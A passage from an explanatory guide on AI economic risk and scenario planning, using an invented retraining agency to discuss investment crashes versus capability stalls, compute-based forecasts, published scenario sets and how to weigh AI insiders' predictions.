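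AI differs from telecoms in two ways. Most of the fibre was idle in 2001, whereas rents for old AI chips in May 2026 were still high enough to suggest that customers wanted all the chips they could get. Fibre also lasts for decades, so video companies could use the 2001 glut years later, but AI chips may be worth little after four to six years. If a crash left chips idle for three of those years, they would lose much of their value for good, and mainly the buildings and grid connections would remain.

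### How one can cause the other

A stall can cause a crash because investors pay in advance for growth. In the earlier share example, lowering the expected growth rate from 6% to 4% cut the fair price by a third. A developer that gains little from training a bigger model also has less reason to order chips, and those orders are the chip maker's revenue. Share prices may fall before public tests reveal the stall, because people inside the companies learn of it first and some investors talk to them.

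A crash can also cause a stall. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports an OECD warning about this. If profits disappoint, valuations fall and borrowing costs rise. Companies then delay or abandon data centres, which leaves less compute for developing and running AI later.

A funding crash takes time to affect capability. Installed chips keep running, and owners will usually finish a data centre that is nearly complete, so models could stay on their old trend for a year or more after investors stop providing new money. This delay makes the order of events useful evidence. If prices and building plans collapse while test results stay on trend, the problem is more likely to be funding than technology, although a lack of funding may cause technical problems later.

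A crash also makes compute cheaper for the survivors. By the earlier payback formula, a company that pays $1 billion for equipment with a five-year life must earn $264 million a year after running costs to make a 10% return. Suppose it goes bankrupt after a year and its lenders sell the equipment for $300 million. The buyer needs only $95 million a year over the remaining four years for the same return, so it can charge customers much less. Although total compute grows more slowly after a crash, a small developer or a university might then afford experiments that only the largest companies could pay for before.

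### How much slower growth in compute would matter

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to put numbers on the link from compute to capability. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on the compute used to train it, multiplied by the quality of the training methods. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, which also use compute, and improvements may get harder to find as they accumulate. Both compute and the time horizon had grown at roughly constant rates since 2019. Under these conditions, the two growth rates must be proportional:

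future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. The earlier example with invented numbers was more optimistic because it assumed that methods would keep improving at their old pace after compute stopped growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a fixed amount of compute still produces better methods, but each improvement takes longer than the last, and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

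Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were built with nearly the same methods, so differences in their time horizons came mainly from compute. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation across roughly four orders of magnitude, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call this result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

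They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, models reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown starts.

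Those dates are already outdated. They assume the horizon doubles every seven months, its long-run rate. At the faster pace since 2024, it would pass one working month during 2027, before the slowdown in compute begins. The faster pace also poses a problem for the theory. Unless compute growth sped up by a similar amount, the ratio between the two growth rates isn't fixed.

The proportional rule is still useful for judging how bad a crash would have to be. According to 冯, the OECD found that the computing performance per dollar of leading AI chips has risen 49% a year. At that rate, a company could cut its spending on chips by a third and still buy as much new compute as the year before. Suppose a developer owns 100 units of compute at the end of 2027, having bought 60 of them that year, and retires none in 2028. These figures are invented, apart from the 49%.

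| Chip spending in 2028 | New compute | Total at the end of 2028 | Horizon's doubling time under the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 179 | 279 | 4 months (the old trend) |
| Stays the same | 89 | 189 | 6 months |
| Halves | 45 | 145 | 11 months |

Even when spending halves, the developer ends the year with more compute than it started with. But an 11-month doubling time would meet the agency's test for a plateau if it lasted a year at several developers. So a severe crash could produce a stall without any failure of the technology.

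The main assumption behind this result is that chips, not researchers, limit the improvement of methods. Whitfill and colleagues say this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up its own research without needing more chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the time horizon, predicted that compute limits would slow the horizon's growth only somewhat, with extra work on methods making up part of the loss. If AI systems can do that extra work, developers short of money for chips may get more help from the models they already have than the proportional rule allows.

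### Two crashes in the British scenarios

Two of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030 include both a crash and a slowdown. They have the same low capability score, and the market falls in 2028 in both, but for different reasons.

In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of compute and specialised data and reach the limits of current model designs. A market correction in 2028 shrinks credit and business investment in the UK. Many start-ups collapse, but the largest technology companies come through well and the country avoids a recession. The scenario does not specify whether the technical problems caused the correction or the loss of funding made the technical problems worse.

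In "Open Frontier", cheap rivals bring down the leading developers' valuations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, become nearly as good as the best private ones, and most businesses no longer need to pay for the best. Meanwhile, conflict in East Asia has disrupted supplies of compute. The shortage contributes to both the stall and the crash, because it slows progress and pushes customers towards models that need less computing power. Someone who saw the stall and the crash together might easily conclude that one had caused the other.

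Although both scenarios are labelled "stall and crash", they affect workers differently. In "Slow Burn", firms give AI little autonomy, and they mostly cut junior jobs or hire less, though accountancy is among the sectors hit hardest. In "Open Frontier", firms trust AI with more of the work and, helped by cheap software, dismiss junior staff and some middle managers. Reopening accounting courses in response to the crash would therefore be a doubtful choice for an agency in "Slow Burn" and a bad one in "Open Frontier".

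During the telecoms crash, the technology kept improving at full speed, unlike in either of these scenarios. A planner who relied only on these scenarios would conclude that crashes and slow progress occur together.

### What a crash would do to the economy

AI investment has become large enough to affect people who own no AI shares. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected world growth of 3.1% in 2026 because AI spending was offsetting an energy shock from war in the Middle East. The IMF forecast 3.4% for 2027. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, adds that the IMF assumed some cooling of the AI demand boom in these forecasts.

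The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, also examines the risks around that baseline. Deniz Igan, who heads the IMF's world economic studies team, discussed three AI scenarios with 葛 (2026) in another Yicai article, *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*. In the worst scenario, AI's productivity gains do not arrive on schedule. Investors lower their estimates of technology profits, American shares fall 20%, and borrowing becomes harder. By 2028, world output is 1.1% below the baseline. The losses are larger in the United States (1.8%) and in the Asian economies at the centre of the AI supply chain (1.7%).

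Productivity gains could fail to appear because the models have stalled, or because firms are slow to reorganise their work while the models keep improving. The IMF's scenario could therefore be a crash with or without a technical stall.

Press reports also give a higher figure for the IMF's scenario. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that it would cut world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. The 1.1% measures the size of the economy against what it would otherwise have been, while the 1.3 points refer to one year's growth. The IMF stressed that the scenario was not a forecast and did not say how likely it was.

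A 20% fall is much smaller than the Nasdaq's 78%, but it applies to the whole American market. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) puts technology companies at between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If other shares didn't move, technology shares would have to fall by 40% to 60% to pull the index down by 20%, which would count as a crash by Greenwood and colleagues' definition.

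Share prices also matter more to household wealth than they did during the dot-com crash. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) puts the value of American shares at 226% of the country's yearly output, up from 132% in 2001. A 20% fall would therefore destroy wealth worth about 45% of a year's output, compared with about 26% in 2001.

Bloomberg's analysts modelled a similar shock but added a pause in data-centre investment. According to 冯, this reduced world output in the model by 1.3% in the first year, or about $1.6 trillion, and brought American growth almost to a halt. The loss would be greater if banks got into trouble. Georgieva (2026) explains how the damage could spread in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*. The largest cloud companies now issue 10% of investment-grade bonds (those of relatively safe borrowers), up from less than 1% two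 years earlier. Investors around the world also hold AI assets, so losses would cross borders.

None of these estimates amounts to a global recession. With baseline growth of 3.4%, the world economy would still grow by more than 2% even if the entire 1.1% loss estimated by the IMF fell in one year. The agency's own country could do much worse, especially if it exports chips or relies on data-centre construction.

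In the FT-Booth survey published in December 2026, American macroeconomists saw little risk of a recession soon. Their most common answer for when the next one would start was 2029 or later, and they thought the most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending. Menzie Chinn notes in the Econbrowser article that such a collapse would be hard to separate from a stock market crash. A recession in 2029 would come just as the first students on the agency's two-year courses started looking for work.

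Economists who name AI spending as the most likely cause of a recession haven't said that an AI crash would most likely lead to one. The cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more than they did in 2026, and cancelling part of that increase would slow the economy but might not shrink it.

### Observations about money and about capability

The next table sorts the news a planner is likely to see. A credit spread is the interest a borrower pays above the rate on safe government debt.

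| Observation | What it says about money | What it says about capability |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares fall 40% | Investors expect lower profits or want a higher return for the risk | Little, unless tests slow down too |
| Credit spreads widen for data-centre builders | Lenders doubt that they will get their money back | Nothing about today's models, but less compute may slow later ones |
| The rent for a particular chip falls | The chip's owners earn less and may struggle with their debts | Ambiguous: there may be too many chips, or newer ones may do the same work for less |
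| The price of AI output of a fixed quality falls | Bad for sellers unless customers buy much more | Often a sign of better methods or chips, but sometimes only of a price war |
| Revenue per user falls | Sellers are losing pricing power, or their newest users pay less | Very little |
| Customers stop paying extra for the newest models | Developers may not recover the cost of training them | The new models may be no better at real work, or the old ones may be good enough |
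| Several measures of capability slow at several developers | Shares that depend on fast growth are at risk | Strong evidence of a stall if the tests are still hard enough and nobody has paused development |
| Developers cancel chip orders and building sites | Funds are short, or companies expect less demand | Future compute will grow more slowly, unless better methods have reduced the need for it |

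Prices are much more informative when the planner also knows the quantities sold. Suppose the price of AI output of a fixed quality falls by 70% in a year. If customers triple their use, revenue falls by 10% even though AI is doing three times as much work. Something similar but more extreme happened with internet traffic. If use stays flat instead, revenue falls by 70%, and the more likely explanation is that people have run out of things they want the models to do.

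Prices for data centre equipment need similarly careful interpretation. Carollo and colleagues found that memory chips had become more expensive as builders bought them. A fall in those prices would be an early sign of less building or of new chip factories opening, but it would be little evidence of how good the models were.

A fall in share prices is some evidence that the technology has reached its limit, but the most common mistake is to treat it as proof. Suppose the agency puts the chance of a stall at 20% before the shares fall in March 2028 (the figures here are invented). It thinks a fall that large had a 60% chance if AI was stalling and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the chance of a stall rises to 33%. That is a reason to look closely at the tests, but continued progress is still twice as likely as a stall.

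The ratio should be lower still when the fall has an obvious cause other than a stall. According to the Thai news report *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (posttoday, 2026), a Democratic election victory in the United States in November 2026 raised fears of restrictions on AI and data centres and added to a worldwide sell-off in technology shares. METR's new measurements that same month showed some capabilities still growing exponentially. Georgieva lists a cyberattack or an unsettling incident with an advanced model as other possible triggers. A model capable enough to frighten investors would not be evidence of a stall.

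People who follow the technology closely tend to make the opposite mistake and assume that investors will profit as long as the models improve. The IMF (2025) observed that when a technology with uses across the whole economy arrives, profits often fall short of high expectations. Competition can pass the gains on to customers, and the share price may already reflect more success than any company can deliver. By the earlier calculation, Anthropic's revenue must grow 46% a year for five years for investors who bought at the end of its first day of trading to earn 10% a year. If it grows 30% a year, revenue will nearly quadruple, but on the same assumptions about profit those investors will lose a tenth of their money.

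The agency could make this second mistake even if it owns no shares. An adviser who sees the models improving every few months may tell the agency that the 100 electricians' jobs at the data-centre builder paying 15% interest on its loans are safe. But better models won't help the builder refinance those loans, and it may never hire the electricians if its tenants can rent from a bankrupt competitor at a third of the price.

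## Building a set of scenarios step by step

Even if AI's capability, funding and adoption could each take only two or three courses, there would be more combinations than the agency's board could plan for, so its staff have to choose a handful. That choice needs as much care as any forecast, because the board won't test its budget against a future that the staff have discarded.

### From critical uncertainties to five scenarios

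The UK Government Office for Science has built two sets of AI scenarios and explained how. It prepared the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November, and consulted more than 70 experts.

The team began with critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the outcome but whose course is unknown. It chose five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each one, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or contradicted themselves, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, rather than the five they thought most likely.

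In June 2026 the office published a revised set. It kept the five old uncertainties almost unchanged and added labour displacement as a sixth, because in the first set it had mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. Six uncertainties scored from 1 to 5 allow 15,625 combinations, far too many to examine one by one. The office kept many of the earlier themes, rewrote every narrative and added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth".

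| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The new displacement column is the most useful one for a retraining agency. It separates Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy, which a planner who looked only at what AI could do would have treated as one future. The two scenarios have the same capability score and nearly the same adoption score, but their displacement scores are 2 and 4. In Augmented Growth, firms mostly use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, unemployment rises to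 recession levels, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs.

The revision also dropped the combination of highly capable AI and low adoption. The 2023 set had included it in a scenario called "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. The Government Office for Science lists this gap among the new set's limitations. It generally assumed that more capable systems would be more widely used, although laws, habits or restricted access could prevent that. An agency that uses the British set will have to add a scenario with this combination.

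### How a consistency check works

The check that cut 32 combinations to 13 is the core of a method called morphological analysis. The planner takes two outcomes at a time and asks whether both could be true in the same world. Five uncertainties form 10 pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, so the planner answers 40 short questions. Each "no" rules out 8 of the 32 full scenarios, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways.

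The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published several of the decisions it made in building its scenarios, which show how much judgement the method requires. For *The future of AI*, it listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI. It then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible and treated each as a yes-or-no question. That gave 512 combinations, so ruling out one pair of answers to two of the questions removed 128 of them.

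One of the contradictions is between a single developer being a year ahead of all its competitors and the best American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The think tank ruled out this combination in scenarios without an international agreement on AI safety. The contradiction is nearly logical, but taken literally, both statements could be true if the leading developer were Chinese, so the think tank also ruled out that future.

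The Centre for Future Generations also ruled out a US-China arms race in worlds where AI cannot automate AI research, because it thought neither government would see AI as important enough. But governments might be just as likely to race towards a capability that nobody has reached.

The think tank also left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It considered this combination plausible but less relevant to policy than worlds with misuse. This is a reasonable way to save space, but someone who reads only the finished scenarios could conclude that open models always lead to disaster. A planner should therefore record whether each discarded combination was impossible, unlikely or merely less useful.

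The test for independence also depends on who is planning. The think tank dropped a global economic crisis because it saw this as a cause of slower AI development, and it dropped job losses and rapid uptake because it saw them as consequences of other parameters. Those omissions suit someone writing rules for AI developers, but the retraining agency needs to know about all three.

After removing the contradictions, the think tank grouped what was left into about ten stories, which became five scenarios with two endings each. Reviewers changed some of them. For example, the first draft assumed an arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts expected a long, tense stand-off, so the published scenario has both endings.

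### A single scale and a single story

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, uses a simpler design. It varies only capability, with four paths in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For each path, it describes what AI can do in 2030 using nine indicators, from language to physical manipulation. It also uses trends to estimate the length of task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate. If progress stalls, that length doubles once from its 2025 level and then stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer. If it continues, the trend holds, and if it accelerates, each doubling is 10% faster than the one before. For software engineering, the estimates for mid-2030 are four hours, two days, 24 days and more than a month, respectively.

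Because the paper covers only one factor, it can give detailed arguments for and against each path, along with a historical parallel. The parallel for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Eight variants allow for uneven progress, such as AI that improves at office work but still can't remember what it learned last week. The paper is much less useful on money and jobs. Hobbs and colleagues list lower investment as one possible cause of a stall and note that a technical stall could also coincide with high investment, but they don't develop the two cases separately. The agency could use the four paths to define its capability axis, but they aren't a complete set of scenarios.

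Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a single story in dated episodes instead of crossing axes. They began the story in mid-2025 and asked at each stage what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The finished story ends with companies and countries racing ahead. The team later wrote a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises and includes a slowdown.

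Writing a scenario as a story with dates exposes contradictions that a table of scores can hide. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project gives an example from a scenario it wrote after *AI 2027*. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, but then noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying. They had to add, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop the verification technology. A table with a row for "international agreement: yes" would not have revealed the problem.

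The drawback is that a detailed story feels more likely than it is. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writers and readers can anchor on one scenario, argue over minor details, and become more confident without resolving what confused them. The title *AI 2027* added to this problem. At publication, the team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, and they added a note saying so in November 2025. How well the story has matched events is a separate question from whether the design is useful.

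Past automation created new kinds of work for the people it displaced, so governments may assume that retraining will succeed again. The AI Futures Project asks them to write down what happens if AI automates all knowledge work, including whether there are enough manual jobs for everyone who needs one and how long automated researchers would take to build robots that can do those jobs too. A retraining agency's staff have an obvious reason to leave that scenario out, so it makes sense for someone outside the agency to check its list of scenarios.

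### How many, how far ahead, and with whose policies

A set should have enough scenarios to make the plan fail in different ways, but few enough for the board to remember. People tend to see two scenarios as a good future and a bad one, and with three they often treat the middle one as the forecast. The think tank's ten endings cover more possibilities, but the agency would have to test every proposed course ten times. A useful rule is to merge two scenarios if the agency would divide its money the same way in both.

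The scenarios should cover the period in which the decision has consequences, which can extend well after the funding ends. A student who starts a two-year course in January 2029 finishes in January 2031 and then needs the occupation to last. The agency should therefore describe each scenario year by year to the end of 2031 and add a short sketch to 2035. Similarly, the Government Office for Science describes 2030 in full and gives a brief outlook to 2040. In its outlook for the Slow Burn scenario, several quiet years could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. In that case, accounting courses that seemed successful in 2031 might look like a mistake by 2034.

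Planners also have to decide whose actions belong in the scenarios. Both British sets are "policy-off", meaning they leave out new interventions by the UK government. Otherwise, a department testing a policy could find that government action in the scenario had already solved the problem. Other governments still act. In Take-Off, for example, the American government brings the leading US companies into a public-private partnership. The 2025 report concedes that it is implausible for the UK government to do nothing until 2030. It also says the team deliberately left out any largely benign future. Members of the public who discussed that set found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, so the set may have reinforced a bias they already had.

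For the agency, the rule means leaving out its own programme but including the treasury and foreign governments. It also excludes some ready-made sets of scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) combines the pace of AI progress with workforce readiness to give four futures for 2030. This set suits a company deciding where to invest, but the agency's job is to prepare the workforce, so workforce readiness partly depends on the decision it is trying to test.

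A deliberate slowdown is harder to place. The Centre for Future Generations made a binding international limit on AI development one of its nine parameters, and in its "Diplomacy" scenario a major accident leads to much slower growth in training compute. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project built a whole scenario, *AI 2040*, around a slowdown. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare.

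The word "slowdown" could easily mislead a retraining agency. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview about the plan, reports that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Under the plan, development slows only after AI has become extremely capable, and existing systems keep spreading. A pause agreed in 2027 would affect jobs very differently from one agreed in 2030. The agency should therefore test a pause as a shock within each scenario, once at an early date and once at a late one, rather than give the slowdown its own scenario. It can then see whether its plan would change.

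### The agency's twelve combinations

In the invented example, the agency chooses three paths for AI capability. Capability may stall (by the agency's earlier test for a plateau), continue to improve at its recent pace, or accelerate because AI does much of the work of AI research. Funding either holds or crashes. Adoption is either gradual, with employers using AI for many tasks but keeping people responsible for most of the work, or fast, with employers handing whole jobs to AI. These paths give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations for the period to the end of 2031.

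| Capability | Funding | Adoption | What the agency does | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Crashes | Gradual | Keeps: **stall and crash** | Investors lose the growth they paid for |
| Stalls | Crashes | Fast | Merges into stall and crash | Budgets and construction jobs suffer in the same way |
| Stalls | Holds | Gradual | Strikes out | Nothing supplies the revenue growth that investors expect |
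| Stalls | Holds | Fast | Keeps: **stall without a crash** | Wider use of existing models keeps revenue growing |
| Continues | Crashes | Gradual | Merges into crash with continued progress | The same pressures, but weaker |
| Continues | Crashes | Fast | Keeps: **crash with continued progress** | More people need retraining while the treasury has less money |
| Continues | Holds | Gradual | Keeps: **continued progress with gradual adoption** | Jobs change faster than they disappear |
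| Continues | Holds | Fast | Merges into rapid transformation | Office jobs disappear on a similar scale by 2031 |
| Accelerates | Crashes | Gradual | Strikes out | Neither investors nor customers pay for the compute |
| Accelerates | Crashes | Fast | Merges into rapid transformation | Job losses matter more to the agency than investors' losses |
| Accelerates | Holds | Gradual | Merges into continued progress with gradual adoption | Employers' caution protects jobs for the time being |
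| Accelerates | Holds | Fast | Keeps: **rapid transformation** | AI comes to do most cognitive work |

The agency rules out only two combinations, and checking conditions in pairs would have missed both. In one of them, progress stalls, funding holds and adoption is gradual. Any two of these can occur together, but all three are unlikely to. At late-2026 prices, investors have paid for years of rapid revenue growth, which must come from better models or much wider use of existing ones. Without either, funding is unlikely to hold for five years.

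The other struck-out combination also lacks a source of money. Research that speeds itself up still needs a lot of compute. If investors have left and employers are buying little, developers might continue for some months on chips they already own, but probably not for years. The agency should restore this combination if a government takes over the funding.

Deciding what to merge takes more judgement. Continued progress with fast adoption is grouped with rapid transformation because it affects workers in similar ways, even though AI research may not be accelerating. The British scenarios support this grouping. In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, unemployment reaches at least recession levels and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, although the two scenarios have different capability scores (3 and 5).

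Under the agency's rule, the two versions of stall and crash should probably stay separate. They differ much as Slow Burn and Open Frontier do, and accounting courses would be a much worse choice in the version with fast adoption. The agency merges them to keep the set at five, so it must test every accounting course against both versions. Merging accelerating capability with gradual adoption is also risky. If only a law or a company's release policy is holding adoption back, a single decision could move the agency from its mildest scenario to its most extreme one.

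Once the agency has chosen its five scenarios, it writes a page of dated events for each. In the first draft of "crash with continued progress", AI shares fall in March 2028, applications for courses rise that autumn, and the treasury gives the agency an extra 20 million in 2029. A reviewer asks where the treasury found the money, since tax receipts have just fallen and every other department wants help too. The agency removes the 20 million, which makes the scenario a much harder test of its plan.

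The set still has no separate path for robots, even though the agency trains electricians. None of the scenarios includes a war that cuts off the supply of chips, a catastrophic accident, or a slow decline in AI valuations without a crash. Each scenario also keeps every factor on one path for the whole period, although progress could continue rapidly until 2028 and then stall. The agency should list these omissions on the same page as the scenarios, so that the board knows the five scenarios don't cover every possible future.

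### How a set goes wrong

Scenario teams often produce a comfortable middle scenario, and organisations then plan for that one alone. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected capabilities in line with the two middle paths of the four, so a busy reader could easily ignore the other two. The British set makes this harder, because its two scenarios with middling capability affect workers very differently. For the agency, the comfortable scenario is continued progress with gradual adoption, since the old plan works better there than in any scenario except the two stalls, and it involves no bad news about money. Staff can test whether the board is using the other four scenarios by deleting them and seeing which budget lines change; if none do, the agency is still planning from a single forecast.

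Scenarios can end up telling the same story at different speeds, especially when a team varies only one factor. One possible sign is that the options rank the same in every scenario, for example if short courses beat long ones in all five. But short courses may also really be the safer choice. To tell the difference, the agency can ask someone to write a plausible future in which long courses win. If that is easy, the set was too narrow.

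Funding and capability are often tied together as well. In the British scenarios, markets fall only where progress slows. In the think tank's "Plateau" scenario, AI reaches technical limits while funding dries up, and in one of its endings AI shares collapse after a huge training run disappoints. The 2023 British set also had disappointed investors only in "AI Disappoints". Funding and capability do affect each other, but the telecoms crash showed that they don't always move together. A planner can check for this assumption by drawing a grid of capability against funding and writing each scenario's name in its square. In these sets, no scenario falls in the square for a crash with continued progress.

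A set of scenarios can go out of date before anyone uses it. The Hobbs and colleagues paper appeared on 3 February 2026, with evidence up to October 2025. In the lowest of its four paths, AI can complete four-hour software tasks half the time in 2030. METR's figure for February 2026 was already 12 hours. That path had become impossible, at least for software, in the month the paper was published, and anyone who used it as the cautious case was preparing for weaker AI than already existed.

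The Centre for Future Generations had a similar problem with Plateau, a scenario in which AI progress has levelled off by late 2026. METR's measurements from November 2026 show some capabilities still growing exponentially. But because the scenario gives dates, readers can see that it was wrong. Even in Plateau, the agency's students would still be affected by AI, since accountants are already using AI agents every day by late 2025.

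The best protection is to define the lowest path by its growth rate from the latest measurement, not by a fixed level. The agency defines a stall as a doubling time at least twice as long as before, so the stall can start from whatever AI can do in January 2027. The Government Office for Science also allows for growth, because AI with a capability score of 1 in 2030 is still substantially more capable than AI in 2026. But it assumes that AI at that score can't drive scientific breakthroughs on its own, and planners should recheck that assumption each time they use the scenarios.

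### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

There is little evidence that all this work leads to better decisions. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016) described evidence of scenario planning's effect on executives' judgement as "almost nonexistent". The few experiments that existed had reached conflicting conclusions. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023), Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues still saw a pressing need for evidence, and thought the coronavirus pandemic had made it more urgent.

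The most relevant experiments involved people making real long-range plans. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three of them. In workshops on transport infrastructure, much of which lasts for decades, participants worked with four scenarios that their companies and agencies intended to use. Two to six days earlier, before seeing any scenario, each participant had judged whether to invest in various pieces of infrastructure, which let the researchers compare those answers with later ones.

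Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall, contrary to earlier findings. But working with a scenario did change how they judged particular investments. They became more favourable to investments that were useful in that scenario and less favourable to those that weren't. So scenarios can change the minds of people who know their field well. The experiments did not measure whether the experts' judgements improved, and it could take decades to find out which investments were right.

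The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of studies that evaluated scenarios, is more positive. Several of the studies suggest that scenarios can help organisations develop robust strategies. The review also credits the process with raising awareness and making people reconsider the assumptions behind their policies, and it recommends involving policymakers directly. These benefits are plausible, but people who have spent months on an exercise may overestimate them.

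Given these experiments, the agency should be careful how it presents its scenarios. If the board spends a whole morning on rapid transformation and ten minutes on the rest, it will probably turn against long courses, whatever the evidence. The agency should give all five scenarios equal time, vary the order in which members read them, and ask each member to divide the 100 million before and after the exercise. Suppose that members who read the stall scenario last want to put an average of 60 million into long courses, and those who read it first want 40 million. With only a dozen members, some of the gap could be due to chance, but the agency should suspect the reading order before it looks for a disagreement about AI.

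## Deciding how far to believe insiders with short timelines

Many of the people who expect the fastest change are current or recent employees of the companies that build AI. These insiders know things about a leading company's models or research that the public doesn't. Many of them have short timelines, meaning they expect AI to match top human experts at most mental work within about five years. They may believe this because of what they have seen, but they may also have something to sell, or have taken the job because they already believed it.

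In the invented example, an executive from an AI company visits the retraining agency in January 2027. The executive tells the board that software will do nearly all accounting work by the end of 2028, so the agency should cancel its accounting courses. The agency's staff can assess the claim in this order:

1. Split the claim into parts and decide which parts the speaker is in a position to know.
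2. List what the speaker gains if people believe it, and what the speaker would gain if they believed the opposite.
3. Ask how the speaker came to work there, and why this person is talking rather than a colleague.
4. Look up the speaker's earlier predictions, word for word, and what happened.
5. Estimate how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false.
6. Before counting a second insider as further evidence, find out what the two have in common.

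The first step sets aside much of this claim. The executive may know how well the company's unreleased models keep books. But employers, auditors and insurers will determine whether small firms trust those models and then stop hiring, and the executive has no private information about them. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed far more about AI's effects than about its pace, so even an honest, well-informed insider can settle only the smaller part of the agency's question.

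### What insiders see and what they want

Insiders see models before the public does, including some that are never released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model may already be helping with research inside a company while outsiders are still judging the company by its last launch. Early access is a real advantage for forecasting the next year, but it helps much less with forecasting 2031, because nobody has seen that year's models.

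| | What they can see | Why they might exaggerate | Why they might understate | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Unreleased models, budgets and plans, often through summaries from staff | To raise money, recruit and gain political influence | To avoid regulation, lawsuits and tips to competitors | Does the claim also appear in a document with legal consequences? |
| Staff | Their own team's work in detail, other teams' work much less | They own shares, and they want their work to matter | Confidentiality rules and fear for their jobs | What did you believe before you joined, and what changed your mind? |
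| Departed staff | What the company had when they left | Attention, or a new cause or employer | Confidentiality agreements, and shares they still hold | When did you last see internal results? |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the company shows them | The danger they study attracts donors and readers | They need the company to let them in again | What did the company refuse to show you or let you publish? |

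Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. If time horizons double every four months, someone who left a company eight months ago last saw models with a quarter of the current horizon.

Pointing to a motive rarely settles a dispute, because the people on the other side usually have one too. In September 2026, Fortune quoted Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, on AI leaders who warn the public about catastrophe: "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons." Perhaps some are, but Huang's company sells AI chips, and restrictions on AI would reduce its sales.

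Selection can fill an AI company with people who have short timelines, even if nobody learns anything there that supports those timelines. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers have short timelines. Leading AI companies hire 10 of those 100 but only 9 of the other 900, because the others find the work less exciting. More than half of the companies' staff then have short timelines, compared with a tenth of the field. If 5 of the 10 speak in public and only 1 of the 9 does, five of the six employees who speak predict rapid change.

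Some insiders joined early because they expected more compute to produce much better models, and they were right. But people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to join, so the number of insiders who hold that view is weak evidence for it. The view of someone who joined as a sceptic and changed their mind after seeing a particular result is stronger evidence, especially if they can describe the result.

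### The prediction about code

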